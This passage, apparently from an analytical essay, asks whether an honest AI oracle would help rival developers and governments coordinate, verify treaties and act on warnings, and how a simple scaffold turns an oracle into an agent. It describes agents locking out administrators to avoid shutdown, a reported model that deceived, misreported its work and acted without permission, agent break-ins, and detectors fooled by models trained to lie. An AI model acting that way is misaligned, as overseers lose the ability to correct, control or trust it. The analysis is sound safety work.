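which is 83% at $p$ = 5%, 43% at $p$ = 10% and only 5% at $p$ = 50%. If an honest oracle convinced both developers that Christiano's coin flip was about right, each would need very little confidence in the other. At 5%, they would need a great deal. No value of $p$ below 100% makes pausing the better reply to a rival that is certain to race.

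OpenAI has written a similar response into its safety framework. Since 2025, the framework has included a provision that the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*).

The oracle has to convince both developers. If one believes $p$ is 10% and the other still believes it is 2%, the second will race. The first can foresee this and should race too.

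The 4% threshold also depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If the loss is $L$ instead of 90, the threshold becomes $4/(10+L)$, which is 10% for a loss of 30 and 0.4% for a loss of 990. Two developers who agree on $p$ can therefore choose differently because one cares more about the people who would die.

An honest answer can even make both developers worse off. Suppose both believed that $p$ was 10% and had paused, and the oracle then tells them that it is 2%. Both now race, and each can expect 3.1 instead of 6. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves that information can similarly leave the defender worse off in games against an attacker. In one of these games, the defender gets 3 without an adviser. With an adviser that privately tells it the state of the world, it gets only 2, because the attacker expects the defender to be well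 informed and changes its move. The two developers would therefore do well to sign an agreement before they ask for $p$.

### Why a rival would doubt the answer

Suppose developer A owns the oracle and tells developer B that $p$ is 10%. If the true figure is 2%, A has a motive to exaggerate. If B believes both the 10% figure and A's promise to pause, B will pause, and A can race alone for a payoff of 8.0 instead of 3.1. B knows this, so B should give the announcement little weight even when it is true.

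A could mislead B without altering any of the oracle's answers. For example, A could ask about the risk in twenty different ways and publish only the most alarming answer. A could also have chosen the oracle's training data with this announcement in mind. A long record of accurate forecasts would help show that the oracle is capable, but A might publish honest answers for years and then lie about the question that decides the race.

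B could inspect the oracle, but *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. The researchers tested four detectors on 13 models that had learned to say the opposite of what they believed, after confirming the hidden beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. The detectors that used the models' internal activity or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 82% (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers), partly because the researchers had chosen models whose beliefs showed in their reasoning. Even with a perfect detector, B would need a cryptographic proof that the published answers came from the model it had inspected.

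Rival developers could build the oracle together. Both sides would agree on the data and the code, watch the training, and run identical copies on their own computers. Both copies should give the same answer to the same question. Bengio proposes something similar on a larger scale, a coalition of governments that funds and controls the most advanced AI under a treaty with verification. Its members could prefer the treaty to no treaty even if they did not trust each other. He would start with democracies and let the group grow.

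The side that is ahead gives something up by sharing. In another of Mattsson and colleagues' games, two players look for a treasure in one of two places and split it if they choose the same place. Each can expect half of it if neither knows where it is or if both do, but a player who alone knows can expect three quarters. A government with the only good oracle is in that player's position. Sharing the oracle would also mean showing a rival how to build one of the most capable AI systems in the world.

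A shared oracle would need access to both sides' secrets to answer questions well about either side's projects. A long series of yes/no answers can reveal an entire file, so the two sides would need to control the questions jointly. They might allow only a few, such as "Has either side trained a model above the agreed limit?"

Each government could also build its own oracle, which would avoid most of these problems. Two honest and capable oracles with similar evidence and reasonable priors should give similar values of $p$, and each government could believe its own. But the governments would have to share the relevant evidence, and a government without a good oracle would have to wait until it had one.

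Answers that anyone can check need the least trust. A's oracle could name an input that makes B's newest model sabotage a program, and B's own engineers could try it. Ten such demonstrations might worry B much more than an announced probability, and B would also learn something useful for its next model. They would not prove that $p$ is 10%, because a model can have many serious faults without being likely to cause a catastrophe.

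### Verifying a treaty

Suppose both sides accept that $p$ is 10%. Each then wants to pause if the other does, so each mainly needs assurance that the other will. If each government could reliably tell whether the other was lying, it could ask, "Will you pause if we do?" A sincere yes would be enough, since neither side would later gain by breaking its word. If $p$ is 2% instead, each side would gain 2 by racing while the other paused. A leader might sincerely promise to pause and then change their mind, or lose an election to someone who would rather race. So lie detection is most useful when the parties give up little by cooperating, and when they give up a lot, they also need to monitor each other.

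Arms control negotiators have faced this problem before. In early 1963, as Daley recalls in *Proving the Negative* (2026), the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed over how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The United States wanted seven visits and the Soviet Union offered three. Later that year they agreed on a treaty that did not ban underground tests.

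An honest oracle could have made three inspection visits more useful than seven without one. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 suspicious tremors in a year and one is a secret test. Seven random visits would have a 7% chance of finding it, and three would have a 3% chance. If an oracle could rank the tremors so that the test was in its top three 60% of the time, visiting those three would have a 60% chance of finding it. The other country wouldn't have to trust the oracle, because the inspectors would be looking for physical evidence. An oracle could rank data centres in the same way, based on their electricity use, chip deliveries and staff movements.

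A secret training run is harder to recognise than a nuclear test, even for inspectors on site, because it may use the same chips in the same building as a legal service for customers. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI interviewed arms control negotiators and concluded that a US–China AI treaty is unlikely. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris says that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt with confidence does not yet exist. He calls a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it, but he expects the two presidents to negotiate directly after an AI disaster that kills many people. An honest oracle might help engineers invent better verification technology before such a disaster.

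Governments also lack basic information about their own companies. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. But no federal law in the United States requires developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. In China, several agencies share oversight, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that have no power to demand access to companies' models. If a government doesn't have these records, its oracle doesn't either. Honest AI systems inside the companies could fill part of this gap. Inspectors could ask a company's research agents whether they had worked on a forbidden model, but the company would have to let inspectors speak to the right agents.

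A treaty also has to make cheating unprofitable. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, argues that the gain from secretly building superintelligence could be tremendous, and that countries should publicly agree to punish any defector by more than it gains. In the game at 2%, a country that races alone gains 2. A penalty just above 2 is enough if inspectors always catch it, but the penalty has to exceed 4 if they catch it only half the time. An oracle that helps inspectors find violations allows smaller penalties, which countries are more likely to carry out. However, the winner of the race might be too powerful for anyone to punish. Manheim hopes a future superintelligence would also learn from the agreement how people wanted it to remedy the defection that created it, but this helps only if the system acts on those wishes.

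If a country can prove facts about itself, its rivals can draw conclusions from what it doesn't prove. Mattsson and colleagues describe a defender that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker can't tell which, its best choice is a minor attack, and the defender scores 2. Suppose an adviser that wants to help the defender can publish proof of its strength. Whenever the defender is strong, the adviser publishes the proof, the attacker stays away, and the defender scores 3. When the adviser publishes nothing, the attacker concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, and the defender scores −10. The defender's average score therefore falls from 2 to −3.5. A government would create the same problem by choosing which of its oracle's provable answers to release, even though an honest oracle wouldn't itself choose answers to help the defender.

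The same inference could be useful in a treaty. Countries that comply would want to publish proof, so their rivals could treat a refusal to publish as grounds for an inspection. Some compliant countries would still refuse, for instance because the proof would reveal where their military computers are.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a government asks its oracle how likely an attack on the electricity grid is next month. The chance is 10% if the government acts and 70% if it doesn't, and it acts if the forecast is 50% or more and not otherwise. No forecast the oracle announces can be correct, because any forecast of 50% or more lowers the chance to 10% and any lower forecast leaves it at 70%. A prediction that changes the outcome it is about is called a performative prediction.

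The sharp cut-off at 50% causes the trouble here. If the government instead acted with a probability equal to the forecast $f$, the chance of an attack would be

$$0.7(1-f) + 0.1f = 0.7 - 0.6f$$

and a forecast of 43.75% would make itself correct. But it would be a poor result for the government, which could reduce the chance to 10% by acting for certain.

An honest oracle would give both conditional figures, 70% if the government doesn't act and 10% if it does. Both stay correct whatever the government decides, and comparing them shows what acting would achieve. The counterfactual oracle, which forecasts what happens if nobody reads its answer, would give only the 70% figure.

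Pairs have two drawbacks. If the government acts, nobody can find out whether the 70% forecast that justified acting was right. The attackers may also read the forecast and choose another target. The question should therefore cover publication and other targets, for example: "If we publish this answer and then protect the grid, how likely is an attack on any part of our infrastructure?"

In Bengio and colleagues' design, the code that releases the predictor's answers handles the effects of publishing them. It can release an answer, withhold it, or use the guardrail to check whether publishing it would be harmful. Any rule about consequences has to be explicit in this code, where people can audit it.

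In the grid example, the code could query the predictor about what would happen after each possible announcement and find that no single figure would be correct. If it then withheld the forecast, the government would do nothing and the attack would remain 70% likely. The guardrail would not block the false answer "10%" either, because it compares publishing an answer with publishing nothing, and both leave the risk at 70%. The code would need a further rule to release the conditional figures in such cases. The rule seems easy to write, but someone has to anticipate the problem.

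Sometimes more than one forecast would prove accurate if announced. Suppose the two developers trust the same oracle, agree that $p$ is 10%, and ask whether they will both pause. If the oracle announces a 95% chance, each expects the other to pause and so pauses too. If it announces 5%, both race. Either forecast would be accurate, but the first leaves each developer with 6 and the second with −4.5. Honesty doesn't determine which one to announce. The designers could write a rule for choosing, but in other cases that rule would give them a lot of influence over events. Or the oracle could report that each developer will probably pause if it expects the other to, and let the developers arrange a pause themselves.

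Mattsson and colleagues count performativity among the fundamental problems with oracles. They add that advice can reverse people's roles. For example, a government that asks how to defend itself might learn enough to sabotage the attacker first, and they ask which side the AI should then favour. Conditional figures solve the numerical problem but don't settle which side to help. An honest oracle favours neither side, so the people who control access to it would have to decide whether the government should get the answer. They could first ask the oracle how likely the government is to use it for a first strike.

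## Whether people can act well on the answers

A government that receives an honest forecast has to understand it, believe it, weigh it against its other aims, decide what to do, and act in time. A failure at any of these steps can waste the forecast. If each step goes right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a correct forecast leads to the right action only about one time in three. Medicine provides some of the clearest evidence on the first two steps, because researchers can compare an AI system's advice with what people did about it.

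### Understanding the answer

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK participants medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name possible causes and choose a response, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult a language model, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

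When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group. In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Many users also left the right condition out of their final answer even though the model had mentioned it. About a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and users were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

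Honesty would help with the second loss, because an honest oracle would give each condition a probability, so the user could see which stood out. It would help less with the first, because the user would have to think to ask which missing symptom would change the answer most. The size of the gap is probably out of date, since the models tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are far behind those of late 2026. The participants were also acting out an illness. But experts can leave things out too. A safety team that describes a training run from memory may omit the one change that made the model dangerous.

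### Trusting the answer too much or too little

Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026). People do both, sometimes with the same system.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on over-reliance with 1,372 people. Participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* gives the figures for the first experiment. People without the chatbot got about 46% of the puzzles right. With it, people got 71% right when it was correct and about 31% when it was wrong. Once they had opened the chat, they followed correct advice more than 90% of the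 time and incorrect advice about 80% of the time. Using the chatbot also made them more confident, even when they were wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not eliminate over-reliance.

This sounds alarming, but people who rely on a chatbot in this way still come out ahead if it is right often enough. If it is right with probability $q$, their expected accuracy is

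$$0.71q + 0.31(1-q) = 0.31 + 0.40q$$

which is above 46% whenever $q$ is more than about 38%. Heavy reliance on a good oracle would therefore be sensible on average. An honest oracle would also say when it was unsure, so that people knew which answers to examine more closely. But if it gives 95% to each of 20 answers, about one of them will be wrong, and nothing in the answers will show which.

The errors may also be most common where people are least able to notice them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a system as its output becomes harder to check. Explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. Many of the most important questions about AI safety concern systems that do not exist yet, so nobody can check the answers.

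Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. An oracle with a long record of good answers would build the same kind of trust.

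Clinics in Kenya run by the company Penda Health provide an example of under-reliance. Their tool, AI Consult, checks a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must read and acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can then ignore it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool.

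In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured outcomes for 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the AI tool and rated about 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and ignored the rest. The panel judged about 72% of these decisions unjustified. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference could easily have been chance. Treatment rarely failed in either group, which also left little room for improvement.

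Honesty alone would probably not have changed much here, because the advice was already sound and clinicians still often followed only part of it. How the tool is deployed and managed seems to matter more. An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians requested it, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made the tool run automatically, and it reduced errors more after managers began encouraging clinicians to use it. When there were too many alerts, clinicians began to ignore them. A laboratory that asks its oracle about every small risk could have the same problem.

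### Approving a bad plan

A laboratory's staff can approve a bad plan even if every statement they have heard about it is true. This can happen even if they understand the oracle's answers, trust them exactly as much as they should, and have the final say.

People can make bad decisions even with an honest adviser. They overlook consequences that they would have cared about at once if someone had mentioned them. King Midas, for example, did want more gold, but he hadn't thought about what would happen to his food. People also favour plans that score well on respectable measures, such as jobs or growth, and they find excuses for plans they have already invested in. Even the order in which they hear true statements can affect what they decide.

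These mistakes become more serious when people choose from many plans. Suppose each plan has a true value $V$, and the staff's approval of it is

$$A = V + E$$

where $E$ is their error. Let $V$ and $E$ be independent and normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The staff look at 1,000 plans and choose the one they like best. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. Approval varies more than either of its parts, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the winner's approval is about $3.24 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 4.6$. Its expected true value is

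$$\mathbb{E}(V \mid A) = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2}\,A = \frac{A}{2} \approx 2.3$$

because the two standard deviations, $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_E$, are equal. On average, then, half of the winner's apparent advantage is error. The staff tend to pick a plan that they have overrated, even though they overrate and underrate plans equally often.

The winner is still far better than an average plan, so the staff should expect some disappointment but have not been harmed. The effect matters most when they compare the plan with doing nothing. If carrying it out has drawbacks worth 3 units, a plan that appears to be worth 4.6 seems to gain 1.6 but loses 0.7 on average. Honest answers would help a great deal by correcting the staff's factual mistakes. If those corrections halved the standard deviation of $E$, only a fifth of the apparent advantage would be error, and the winner's true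 value would rise to 2.9.

However, errors may not be normally distributed. In an older AI safety thought experiment, an evil superintelligence works as an oracle. It has to answer honestly, so its only freedom is to choose which future worlds to show people for their approval. It designs a "siren world", which seems irresistible but contains terrible suffering, hidden in details that people inspecting it never reach. They find the world strange at first, then fascinating. They get a satisfying answer to every doubt and seem to learn more and more about their own values.

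An honest oracle would not design a siren world, which looks appealing but hides suffering. If siren worlds are possible, though, people could find one themselves by searching widely enough for the future that appeals to them most. The search ranks worlds by how good they look, and a siren world can rank above a good one because everything in it serves to convince an observer that its people are happy, while people in a good world spend their time on other things. This can happen even if good worlds are more common, as one might expect, since a siren world has to contain both the suffering and the means of hiding it.

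To see how quickly this could become a problem, suppose that one plan in 1,000 is a siren, with an apparent value of 10 and a true value of −20. The other plans are as before. (These figures are invented.)

| Plans compared | Chance that at least one is a siren | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 10% | −0.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −11.8 |

With these numbers, comparing ten plans is useful, but comparing 1,000 is disastrous. People can reduce the danger by comparing fewer plans or by accepting the first one that is good enough. Sirens may be much rarer than one in 1,000, which would make wider searches safe, but nobody knows how rare they are. If the laboratory used yes/no questions to extract the 10-kilobyte plan with the highest predicted approval, it would in effect search $2^{80000}$ files and could find a siren even if sirens were extremely rare.

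Few people would do this deliberately, but a laboratory could do something similar by accident if it kept asking for new proposals until its board was enthusiastic about one.

### Asking what we would regret

The natural reply is to ask the oracle again about regret before adopting a plan. The oracle would tell Midas that his food would turn to gold, and it would describe the suffering in the siren world.

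This is a good reply. Suppose the question exposes 99% of the sirens and does not affect the other plans. The chance that 1,000 plans include an undetected siren then falls from 63% to about 1%, and the winner's average true value rises from −11.8 to about 2.1. The check makes a wider search safe up to a point, but a search through a million plans would still almost certainly include a siren that passed it.

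The sirens that pass are likely to do so because of problems with people's standards, since the oracle can supply any facts it knows. Suppose a plan would create a permanent world body that controls all large computers. The laboratory's staff have never considered whether future generations should be able to abolish it, so their present values may not settle whether they would regret the plan. If they first heard about disasters the body would prevent, 80% of them would end up approving, but only 30% would if they first heard about ways it could abuse its power.

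An oracle that treated the two orders as equally likely would predict 55% approval, which hides the effect of the order. The staff can find this effect by asking how much their approval would vary with the order in which they learned the facts. If 95% would approve in any order, the plan probably fits values they already have. If approval would range from 30% to 80%, it depends heavily on the presentation. The oracle can tell them this, but it can't tell them which order gives the right result, because they have no settled standard for it to report.

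People's values can also change when they hear the answer. If they always judge regret by their later values, they will accept any change that leaves them satisfied, including the siren world, whose visitors have no regrets afterwards. Judging by present values would rule out the siren world, but some changes in values are improvements, and people who always use their present values can't learn that they were wrong. A slave owner in 1800 who asked about a plan to free all slaves might have regretted it by the values he held that day, and been glad of it after listening to the people he had enslaved.

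A cautious laboratory could approve a plan only if it is acceptable under both sets of values. This would delay some moral progress, though the laboratory could reconsider rejected plans later. The approach works less well when waiting is itself dangerous.

Acting well on the oracle's answers is harder when a plan leaves decisions for later. Suppose the plan is to learn more about what people want and then use a set procedure to decide what to do next. The staff might approve of every step and still reach an outcome that none of them would have chosen. They could ask the oracle whether people who started with very different values would all reach the same conclusion. If so, the procedure may have found something that everyone has reason to accept, or it may have erased whatever made their starting points different. Even if the oracle predicts that people will agree, people still have to judge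 whether the procedure that led them there was a good one.

### Deciding to act on a warning

People who understand and believe a warning may still not act on it. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching, because cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. With an honest oracle, the managers could have asked how likely a failure would be the next morning and in warmer weather. The answers would have made the warning harder to dismiss as inconclusive, but the pressure to launch would have remained.

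Famous disasters can't show how often officials ignore warnings, because when officials heed a warning, often nothing happens and nobody remembers it. An oracle could lose credibility if its warning helped prevent a disaster and people then mistook the warning for a false alarm.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI acted on unwelcome results and was also in conflict with people whose work was to find them. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* quotes safety chief Saachi Jain as saying that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* adds that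 it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, so the company gave up something valuable by cancelling the release.

This is evidence that a developer can act on a bad result, even without an oracle. But the circumstances were favourable. The public was already worried about the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI had another product ready. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that the company launched GPT-6.1 Sol that same week at a fifth of the price of Astra. The decision also concerned only public release. Many of the known break-ins by AI agents involved internal models that OpenAI had never planned to release, so withholding a model from customers does not prevent that kind of harm.

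In the same week, OpenAI confirmed it had fired three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides give very different accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

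Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator investigating the break-in. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected someone had leaked details of its models' design to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who helped METR with the investigation. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the press. Security staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in their chats with him on the app Signal. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this purpose, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Wang says she was told she was dismissed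 for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. An honest oracle with the company's records could estimate whether any of the three had leaked secrets, but the disappearing messages may have left nothing for it to read. OpenAI would also decide who could question it.

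The dismissals could discourage other employees from reporting bad news. Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders, while OpenAI says it encourages open disagreement. If Korbak is right, an oracle would help less than one might expect, because employees may fear losing their jobs if they ask it alarming questions and pass on its answers.

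Outsiders could put pressure on a company that ignored such answers if they could see them. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that in November the company announced that staff from four organisations will work inside it as assessors, with access to some internal models, training processes and employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

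The terms for publication matter as much as access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms for Apollo Research, one of the four. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. These terms are much better than silence, and a company could also apply them to an oracle's answers. Readers would then know that something was missing, but they might not know whether it would have changed their minds.

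### Acting in time

Good advice can also arrive too late to use. Penda first planned to check a clinician's decisions when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it uncomfortable to change them, so Penda moved the check earlier. It also chose a faster model over ones that reasoned better, because clinicians needed the advice while they were still deciding.

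AI companies have the same difficulty on a larger scale. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts* reports the dismissed researchers' claim that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown. By September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had called for one too. What leaders were willing to say had changed quickly, though probably more because of the break-in than the petition. But the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed, and the code of conduct that American technology executives accepted that month was voluntary. Each company could still do better by racing if it expected its rivals to race.

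Suppose an oracle warns that a fault in a laboratory's agents will cause serious harm within 60 days, with every day equally likely. If the laboratory takes three weeks to decide and shut the agents down, there is a 35% chance that the harm comes first. If it takes two days, the chance is about 3%. The laboratory can use an honest oracle to forecast this delay by asking when its board is likely to act and which approval will take longest.

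The laboratory can save more time by deciding in advance what it will do. For example, it could write down that any answer above 5% means shutting the agents down that day, and give one person the authority to do it. This also makes it harder to invent reasons for ignoring the answer. But a rule written in advance can be wrong for the case that arises, so someone has to be free to override it. Each person who can stop or change the response makes it more careful but slower, and the delay is a disadvantage if the danger comes from agents that act within minutes.

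## Turning an oracle into an agent, and the pressure to do it

An owner who finds people too slow at acting on the oracle's answers can have a program do it instead. The program can be short, and the oracle doesn't have to change.

### A short program that makes an agent

Suppose a company wants to move its customer records to a new database by morning. A programmer writes a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the oracle repeatedly. It works like this:

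1. List the actions available now, such as the commands the program could run.
2. For each action, ask the oracle how likely the company is to reach its goal if the program takes that action and then carries on in the same way.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Record what happened and include it in the next questions.
5. Go back to step 1 until the records have moved.

At each step $t$ the program therefore picks

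$$a_t = \underset{a \in A_t}{\operatorname{arg\,max}}\; Q(G \mid h_t, \mathrm{do}(a))$$

where $A_t$ is the list of actions, $G$ is the goal and $h_t$ is the record so far.

Comparing 50 actions at each of 200 steps takes 10,000 questions. At one second per question, that is a little under three hours, or 3 minutes and 20 seconds if the oracle can answer the 50 questions of each step at the same time. Comparing every possible sequence of 200 actions in advance would take about $10^{340}$ questions. The program avoids this because "carries on in the same way" leaves the later steps to the oracle's forecast. This forecast is difficult because the oracle has to predict what its own later answers will make the program do. A weak oracle would do badly on tasks where an early action helps only much later.

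Bengio and colleagues put any agency that their system needs into a scaffold of this kind, where people can read and audit it.

### What survives the conversion

Every answer is still honest. The goal is visible in a line of code, and each action leaves a record of the 50 probabilities that led to it. METR's investigators had no evidence as clear when they tried to work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

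A program can turn an oracle into an agent by asking it how likely each action is to achieve a goal, then taking the action with the highest probability. Suppose the goal is to keep a website online all year. The administrators might switch the site off for repairs, so the oracle gives a 97% chance of success if the program leaves them alone and 98% if it locks them out. Both answers are honest, and the program locks the administrators out even though nobody trained it to resist control. A more capable oracle would make this problem worse by recognising more ways to achieve the goal by resisting control.

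The program also finds the oracle's mistakes. Suppose one question in 100,000 hits a blind spot, where a damaging action looks almost certain to succeed. A person who asks about 200 actions has a 0.2% chance of hitting one. The program asks about 10,000 actions, so its chance is about 10%, and if it hits one, it takes the damaging action because that action looks best. Even if the oracle is well calibrated, so that 95% of the statements to which it assigns 95% probability are true, most of the ones that a search picks out can still be false. An oracle that calculated the posterior $P_n$ exactly would already have allowed for this, but a real one only approximates it.

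Eli, a LessWrong user, ran into the same difficulty in a sketch of a planning oracle. One part of the system generates hundreds or even millions of plans for achieving a request, and a model of human preferences ranks them. The oracle's user then explores the best ones in a simulation and either carries out the chosen plan or has the AI do it, a final step that Eli marks as optional. Eli's list of unsolved problems includes how to stop the planner from finding plans that exploit blind spots in the preference model.

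### The dispute over tool AI

People argued about this conversion long before anyone could build a capable oracle. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) partly for ignoring the difference between tools and agents (Karnofsky 2012, reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*). Google Maps, for example, is a tool that scores possible routes and displays the best one. It has no goal that tricking the driver would serve, and the driver can ignore the route or ask for another.

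Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two instructions each. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The tool then explains the calculation to the user, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the two instructions, and Karnofsky thought this should be the default picture of advanced AI. In this description, a programmer could turn a tool into an agent by changing only the second instruction.

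Yudkowsky replied that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase and that the danger lies in the mathematics behind it. A system that chooses its explanations for their effect on the user can do harm without acting. In an example he took from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. Unlike an honest oracle, the system answers that death is certain so that the patient gives up and dies, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

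Other parts of the reply still apply to an honest oracle. People often can't check a plan even when the system explains it. If an oracle proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, they may have to trust that the protein will fold as predicted. Most software also already acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory automatically, and cars apply stability control when they skid. Programmers involve a person when that person's advice is worth the delay, which it often isn't.

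Karnofsky had anticipated the argument that people would build agents to gain power over their rivals. He wrote that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of greed, and would be unlikely to apply a theory of friendly AI. He concluded that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. In the discussion under the reprint, one reader compared this to hoping that scientists would agree not to build the atomic bomb. Another pointed out that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has built a cobalt bomb. The first reader answered that a planet-destroying weapon benefits nobody, whereas AI seems to offer something extremely valuable. This distinction is fair, because people who agreed not to build agents would be giving up something useful.

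In 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had come to take the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives his longer account. Because of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, he now thought an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Reinforcement learning also seemed to make the transparency he had hoped for extremely hard to achieve. He still saw some potential in tools, but he thought there was a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

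### Two arguments for agents

The best-known case against relying on tool AIs is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. It contains two arguments that are easy to confuse with each other.

One pressure to turn an oracle into an agent is economic. An agent can act faster and more often than a person who has to read each suggestion first, so companies that use agents will outcompete companies that use tools. The oracle's honesty does not reduce this pressure and may add to it, because a company has less reason to check answers from an oracle it knows to be honest.

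The other argument is that agents will be more intelligent. Learning and reasoning involve choices about which data to collect, which experiment to run, how long to think and which tools or records to consult. A system that learns to make these choices well will get more out of the same computing power.

Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce how much is needed. Suppose a machine has 1,024 settings and fails at some unknown setting and every higher one. Someone who tests the middle setting, then the middle of the remaining range, and so on, finds the lowest faulty setting in 10 tests. Someone who can't choose the settings and sees results in random order needs about 680 on average.

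But a person can run those 10 tests on an oracle's advice. The argument is stronger for choices a system makes thousands of times an hour, such as which of many lines of reasoning to continue. Yudkowsky's older argument that every oracle is an agent rests on the same kind of choice. Assuming a capable honest oracle means assuming that somebody has found a way for it to make these choices without having goals in the outside world. The assumption does not guarantee that the next version will keep up with rival agents that gather their own data.

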